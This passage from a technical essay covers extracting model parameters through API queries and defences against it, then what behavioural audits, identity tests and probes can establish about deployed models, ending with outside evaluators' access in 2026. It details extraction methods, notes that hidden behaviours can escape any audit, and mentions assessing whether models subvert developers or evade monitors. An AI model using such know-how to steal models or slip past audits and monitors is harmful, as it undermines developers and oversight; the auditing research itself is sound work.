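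Rounding the outputs usually does the latter. If a provider rounds the score $f(x)$ in the earlier example to two decimal places, each value may be off by up to 0.005. With a step of 0.001, the second difference may then be off by up to 20, which makes it useless. With a step of 0.5, however, the error is at most 0.04, so the attacker can still measure the slope changes of 3 and −2. Larger steps fail only when the bends are too close together. Noman and colleagues used larger intervals to defeat rounding, according to *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) found that rounding probabilities to two or three decimal places weakened some attacks, but they still did far better than attacks using labels alone.

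An attacker can estimate hidden action probabilities if the agent samples its actions and the attacker can repeat a query. About 2,500 repetitions reduce the standard error of each estimate to 0.01 or less. If the agent always takes the highest-scoring action, hiding the scores leaves some information that the attacker cannot recover. This may be little more than the scale of the scores if the attacker can choose continuous inputs, but it is more if there are finitely many states.

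Limiting queries lowers the rank only if the limit is very strict. The pole-balancing network has 337 visible dimensions and two actions, so determining its parameters from exact probabilities takes at least 337 queries. The 2020 attack on the network with 100,000 parameters needed 3 million queries. At 1,000 queries a day per account, sending that many would take one account eight years, but it would take the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported about three hours.

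For the final layer of a language model, a limit per prompt is more effective. Each prompt has an unknown hidden vector with $h$ entries. If the attacker sees no more than $h$ scores for a prompt, almost any matrix $W$ can explain them with a suitable hidden vector, so the attacker learns nothing about $W$ from them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues suggest such a limit, but note that the provider would have to track queries across all users. They also suggest placing a nonlinear layer before the output, which invalidates the rank argument but requires a lot of computation. Adding random noise in extra dimensions of the final layer requires less, and hides the model's true width by raising the apparent rank.

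Kurian and Aysu's defence TraintoDefend changes the weights by training pairs of neurons to have similar incoming weights. Similar neurons are harder to distinguish but, unlike identical ones, do not lower the rank. Existing attacks did not break the defence within 48 hours, but Wu and colleagues found that this was because the attacks grouped measurements from different neurons together. A better grouping rule raised the share of first-layer weight vectors recovered, up to scale and sign, from 0 to 100 per cent in all six networks they tested, with a relative error of at most $2^{-22.27}$.

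Randomising a policy can help an attacker. As a defence, Behzadan and Hsu propose choosing at random among all actions whose expected reward is within a fixed margin of the best, but they did not test it. (Their published pseudocode reverses the inequality, so it would choose among the actions outside the margin instead.) Unlike a greedy agent, an agent using this defence would reveal which other actions come close to the best, and it would probably visit more states.

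Restricting the inputs is a more reliable way to lower the rank. If a service accepts only states that occur in normal operation, some parameters of a neuron that never switches in those states stay hidden. A language model's fixed vocabulary restricts inputs in a similar way. None of this prevents imitation, because a copy that will operate in the same states needs only the service's ordinary answers.

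## What an audit of behaviour can establish about a trained model

An auditor who can only observe a model's behaviour faces the same limits as an attacker. An attacker may be content with any parameter vector that behaves like the target, but an auditor usually wants to make a claim about the parameters the developer deployed. Behaviour supports such a claim only if the claim is true of every parameter vector that produces the same behaviour.

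Suppose the claim is true of one parameter vector and false of another with the same occupancy measure. Both vectors produce the auditor's data with the same probabilities, so any test accepts the claim equally often in both cases. If a test accepts the claim 95 per cent of the time for the first vector, it does so for the second too. Recording whole runs doesn't help, because two memoryless policies with the same occupancy measure choose actions with the same probabilities in every state they visit, and so produce the same runs with the same probabilities.

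Konda states this principle for attention networks. For example, if one layer makes all tokens identical, an audit of inputs and outputs can't even establish whether the next layer's score matrix is zero.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because finite data may not settle a claim that the exact occupancy measure would settle. For example, an auditor can refute the claim that an agent switches with probability exactly one half in state 1, but can only confirm that the probability is close to one half.

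### Common audit claims

The table applies this test to claims that auditors might want to make.

| Claim | Is it true of the whole equivalence class? |
|---|---|
| The agent has certain action probabilities in visited states | Yes |
| A particular weight has a certain value | Only if that weight is identifiable |
| The network contains a particular circuit | Only if every network with the same behaviour contains it |
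| The agent never takes an action under a certain condition | Only if the condition is confined to visited states |
| The developers trained the agent on a certain reward | Usually not, because other rewards lead to the same policy |
| Two models have the same parameters | Only if the parameters are identifiable |

Behaviour can establish only some facts about a circuit, which is a group of neurons and weights that together carry out one step of a computation. For example, the network with the score $2\,[x]_+ - 2\,[x-1]_+$ has two neurons, and both are on for large inputs. The network $2 + 2\,[-x]_+ - 2\,[1-x]_+$ gives the same score for every input but has no neuron that is on for large inputs, so behaviour can't show that such a neuron exists. It can show that one neuron switches on or off at 0 and another at 1, because the score of a ReLU network can bend only where a neuron switches.

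An auditor can prove that a conditional behaviour exists by observing it once. Proving its absence is harder, because even after 10,000 independent runs without the behaviour, the auditor can only be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000. This limit applies only to runs drawn from the same distribution as the audit's, so it doesn't cover a behaviour whose trigger never occurs in the audit environment. Theoretical results also show that some behaviours can be planted so that no feasible test of the model's outputs will find them.

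Whether an ambiguous reward matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate note that someone who only wants to imitate an agent can use any reward that reproduces its behaviour, while someone who wants to understand its motives needs the true one. An auditor of motives therefore needs the true reward.

### Two agents that pass the same audit

Two policies with equal occupancy measures in one environment can behave differently in another. Suppose we add a third state, "jammed", to the two-state machine. Switching in the jammed state restarts the machine in state 1, and staying leaves it jammed. The machine never jams in the audit environment, but in deployment one in ten attempts to switch out of state 2 jams it.

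Two agents use the features $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,2)$ and $(1,1,0)$ in the three states. Agent A has the parameters $(0, 5, -2.297)$ and agent B has $(0, -5, 2.703)$. Both switch with probability 0.5 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. In state 3, A switches with probability 0.993 and B with probability 0.007. The table shows their occupancy measures with a discount factor of 0.5.

| | Audit, A and B | Deployment, A | Deployment, B |
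|---|---|---|---|
| (1, stay) | 0.3810 | 0.3782 | 0.3756 |
| (1, switch) | 0.3810 | 0.3782 | 0.3756 |
| (2, stay) | 0.0952 | 0.0946 | 0.0939 |
| (2, switch) | 0.1429 | 0.1418 | 0.1409 |
| (3, stay) | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.0139 |
| (3, switch) | 0 | 0.0071 | 0.0001 |

In deployment, B leaves the machine jammed almost 300 times as often as A. No number of runs in the audit environment would reveal this difference, but one recorded action in state 3 would identify the agent with more than 99 per cent reliability.

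An auditor who knows how the deployment environment works can still bound the difference between the two agents. They behave identically until a run reaches a state that the audit missed, so the auditor can calculate the probability $u$ that a run reaches such a state before it ends from the observed behaviour and the known environment. The two occupancy measures differ by at most $u$ in any entry, and the normalised expected rewards also differ by at most $u$ if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1.

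Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be this probability for a run that is now in state 1 or 2. They satisfy

$$u_1 = 0.5\,(0.5\,u_1 + 0.5\,u_2), \qquad u_2 = 0.5\,\bigl(0.4\,u_2 + 0.54\,u_1 + 0.06\bigr),$$

which gives $u_1 \approx 0.014$. The actual difference in the entry for (3, stay) is also about 0.014, so the bound is nearly exact here. It is reassuring if a jammed machine costs about as much as an ordinary bad step, but not if it could cause a disaster.

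### Testing whether a service runs the stated model

Many companies sell access to models that others developed. To save money, a seller might substitute a smaller model or store the weights at lower precision. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat detecting such changes as a two-sample problem. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets come from the same distribution.

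An auditor can test whether a model's answers have the same distribution as a trusted copy's by comparing pairs of answers and counting the positions at which both have the same token. If answers from different sources match significantly less often than answers from the same source, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are equal. To find out how large a difference can arise by chance, the auditor repeats the comparison many times with two samples from the trusted copy.

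With 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test detected a typical change about three times out of four (median power 77.4 per cent). The changes included watermarks and several kinds of lower precision, though the test was much weaker against 16-bit weights. When the researchers compared different models, using characters instead of tokens, the test detected every substitution except some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75 per cent. It also detected a change more than half the time after only 42 steps of further training. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

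Gao and colleagues point out that their distance can be zero even if the distributions differ, because the test uses only the frequency of each token at each position. Suppose one model outputs "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another outputs "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Both models output "yes" half the time at each position, so the test can't distinguish them. Like the occupancy measure of the coin-tossing agent, these frequencies don't show which events occur together in the same run.

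Zhu and colleagues developed a rank-based test that needs more access to the reference model. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the auditor draws one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy, then uses the copy's token probabilities to rank the service's answer among them. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *DiFR* contrasts such tests of distributions with checks that use a shared random seed, which require the provider's cooperation.

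For models that act as agents, an auditor can test the policy more directly. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a model several tools that would do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which one it calls. It uses 20 situations with 50 samples each, or 1,000 queries in total. To compare two models, it takes the squared distance between their tool frequencies as the test statistic. It calibrates this statistic by repeatedly shuffling the labels that show which model made each choice.

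They compared this test with the other two on 36 models, then on five models with an added system prompt, which is text that a provider places before the user's request. The last two columns show false alarms, because the weights in those cases were identical.

| Test | Different models rejected | Same model rejected | Same model with added prompt rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens | 630 of 630 | 0 of 36 | 10 of 15 |
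| Ranks | 630 of 630 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 15 |
| Tool choices | 630 of 630 | 0 of 36 | 1 of 15 |

Fifteen comparisons on five models give only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, but the difference between the first and last rows is too large to be due to chance. The tool test had less power with fewer samples. It rejected 94 per cent of the pairs that differed with 10 samples per situation, and 66 per cent with 5.

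The false alarms occur when an auditor mistakes a change in behaviour for a change in parameters. A system prompt puts the model in a different state from the one the auditor intended, so the same policy gives different answers. The text tests detect the difference, but the auditor would be wrong to conclude that the provider substituted the model. Wang and colleagues also tested nine services whose configuration they did not know. The tool test accepted seven of them, the rank test two and the token test one. At least five of the nine appeared to use a hidden prompt.

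### Why confirming identity is harder than rejecting it

An auditor who finds one reliable difference in behaviour, and has ruled out a changed prompt or setting, can reject the claim that a service runs the stated model. Confirming the claim would require agreement on every input and proof that no other parameters produce the same behaviour. The tool test measures 20 probability distributions, typically with four to six outcomes each, which gives at most about 100 independent numbers. A model with billions of parameters can change in a vast number of directions without affecting those numbers.

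A pass is weak evidence even against changes that the test can detect. If a third of services alter their model, and the test detects 77.4 per cent of altered models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of unaltered ones, about 11 per cent of the services that pass have altered their model. Repeating the test would lower this share, but only by detecting alterations that change the model's responses to the chosen prompts.

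A dishonest provider can also use the genuine model for only some requests. When Wang and colleagues mixed GPT-5.4 with the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini, the mixture passed the test even though the cheaper model answered 60 per cent of the requests. They also trained a small model to copy a larger one's tool choices in 48 situations. The copy passed in those situations but failed in 12 new ones, so the researchers recommend that auditors keep some test situations secret. They say the test provides strong evidence but not "a complete identity certificate", and that it requires a trusted reference copy, which some closed models don't have.

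Fingerprinting methods identify a model by a pattern characteristic of it. Wang and colleagues report that one such method, LLMmap, distinguishes 42 language model versions with eight queries. A classifier like this can only match a model to one on a list of known models, so it may assign an unfamiliar model to the closest one on the list. In a survey that Wang and colleagues cite, Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap and the token test on 24 resold models, and 45.8 per cent failed the identity check. One service that advertised GPT-5 was running the much smaller GLM-4-9B.

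Other fingerprints consist of a secret trigger and a response that the owner trains into the model. A fingerprint used to prove ownership should survive further training, so that a thief can't easily remove it. That durability makes it less useful for confirming that a service runs the original weights, because a modified copy would show the same fingerprint.

### What a probe can show

Some auditors can also see a model's internal activations. They often train a probe, a small classifier that uses these activations to predict a property of the input or the model's behaviour. The probe's findings may not carry over to another model that behaves identically but has different activations.

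Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that for the final layer they do. Let $h(x)$ be the final hidden vector for input $x$, with $m$ entries, and let $W$ be the matrix that converts it into output scores. A second model has $h'(x)$ and $W'$, and both models give the same scores for every input in some set:

$$W'h'(x) = W\,h(x).$$

The theorem assumes that the vectors $h(x)$ span all $m$ dimensions and that $W$ and $W'$ both have rank $m$. Because $W'$ has full column rank, the equation $W'h'(x) = W\,h(x)$ gives $h'(x) = B\,h(x)$ with $B = (W'^{\mathsf T}W')^{-1}W'^{\mathsf T}W$. Substituting this back gives $W'B\,h(x) = W\,h(x)$, and because the vectors $h(x)$ span the space, $W'B = W$. Since $W$ has rank $m$, $B$ must be invertible. The final hidden vectors of the two models therefore differ only by an invertible linear map. If the output layer has biases, the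 map may include a constant shift and so be affine.

This is the same ambiguity as for a log-linear policy with unknown features. The rank condition on $W$ is plausible for a language model, which has many more tokens than hidden dimensions, but it fails for an agent with few actions. For example, the two equivalent ReLU networks in the circuit example each have two hidden neurons but only one output, and no invertible affine map connects their hidden vectors. The spanning condition can also fail, as it effectively does for the smallest GPT-2 model.

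Under these conditions, a linear probe that works for one model has a counterpart that gives the same result for every input in the other. An individual neuron need not have the same meaning in both models. Suppose the first model has the hidden vector $(h_1, h_2)$ and some property is present whenever $h_1$ is positive. An equivalent model could have the hidden vector $(h_1+h_2,\, h_2)$, whose first entry no longer indicates the property. A linear probe can still detect it by subtracting the second entry from the first to recover $h_1$. Angles between directions and distances between hidden vectors can also differ between the models.

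Lee and Kondor show that a finite-dimensional family of single-output probes is closed under all affine changes only if it consists of the polynomials up to a fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree-one case. In one experiment, a simple type of quadratic probe was clearly better than linear probes at checking whether separate tokens agreed. A linear probe's failure therefore does not prove that the information is missing.

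Because $W$ has full column rank, the final hidden vector is a linear function of the scores. An auditor who sees the full score vector could therefore build any linear probe of the final layer without access to the model's internals. Such a probe can make a pattern in the scores easier to find, but it adds no information to them.

Probes of earlier layers can reveal more, but the theorem doesn't cover them, so their results apply only to the model whose activations the auditor examined. The theorem also covers only the inputs on which the two models agree. If the models differ on inputs outside the audit, the map $B$ may fail there, and so may a monitor that the auditor transferred from one model to the other.

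Real models agree only approximately. Lee and Kondor prove that the models' final hidden vectors then match approximately after a linear map, although the error can be large if $W'$ has small singular values. To compare models in practice, Lee and Kondor ignore directions of the hidden space that no available probe can detect. The remaining space, called the probe-visible quotient, is the same for both models up to an invertible linear map if their probes detect the same properties. Lee and Kondor used this quotient to transfer safety monitors from a Qwen model to a Mistral model without labelled examples from Mistral, and to show where the transferred monitors lacked coverage.

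### Planning an audit

An auditor can begin by calculating the rank of the Jacobian on the audit distribution. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the score differences in the audited states. The matrix $JJ^{\mathsf T}$ has the same rank as $J$ and can be used instead of the Fisher matrix, which is far too big to store for a large network. For 500 states and two actions, $JJ^{\mathsf T}$ has only 500 rows and columns, whatever the number of parameters. The calculation requires the weights, so an outside auditor has to ask the developer to run it or settle for a fitted substitute. The auditor should also report the singular values, since Konda found that ordinary arithmetic can make weakly visible directions look invisible.

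Next, the auditor lists the parameter directions that the audit doesn't detect and removes those that come from known symmetries. In the pole-balancing network, at most 337 dimensions can affect the policy, so an audit with a rank of 200 leaves up to 137 undetected directions that could affect behaviour in other states. The auditor can ignore the 49 directions that never affect the policy.

The auditor can then look for inputs or environments that expose the remaining directions. A state is useful if moving the parameters along an unseen direction would change the agent's score differences in that state. In the example with agents A and B, the unseen direction is $(0,2,-1)$. Its dot product with the features of state 3 is 2, so testing the agents there would expose it. A state with the features $(3,1,2)$ would not, because the dot product is zero. With two actions, each new state exposes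 at most one direction, so the pole-balancing audit would need at least 137 more states. If the auditor can't query the model directly, changing the environment may lead the agent into the necessary states, as in the work on configurable environments.

When reporting the results, the auditor should describe quantities that are the same for all equivalent parameter vectors. The table lists some examples.

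| Instead of | Report |
|---|---|
| Softmax scores | Score differences between actions |
| Weights at an unknown temperature | Weights divided by the temperature |
| A ReLU neuron's weights and bias | Where it switches and how much the slope changes |
| Query and key matrices | Their product |
| A neuron in a language model's final layer | The output of a linear probe on stated inputs |

An auditor can't answer some questions from behaviour alone. To check whether two models have the same parameters, an auditor with access to both weight files can compare them, though this doesn't prove that a remote service uses the file it provided. With access to the weights, the auditor can also choose any input and examine earlier layers. Checking claims about training requires training records, because different training histories can lead to the same weights.

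### Access for outside evaluators in 2026

Outside evaluators gained more of this access during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which aims to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and its own. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team has six members, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings. Model architecture remains off limits, so the evaluators can't work out a network's symmetries or unseen directions without the company's help.

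In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Goodfire will analyse model internals. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes narrower terms. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations, which Transluce says is not comparable to employee-level access. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, one researcher says that the assessors' access is too narrow and that few of them can talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet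 and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo's task shows why evaluators need several kinds of access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Assessing the first claim requires training records, while tests on chosen inputs bear on the second and logs of internal use bear on the third. The fourth concerns OpenAI's monitoring systems as well as its models, so Apollo has to examine both.
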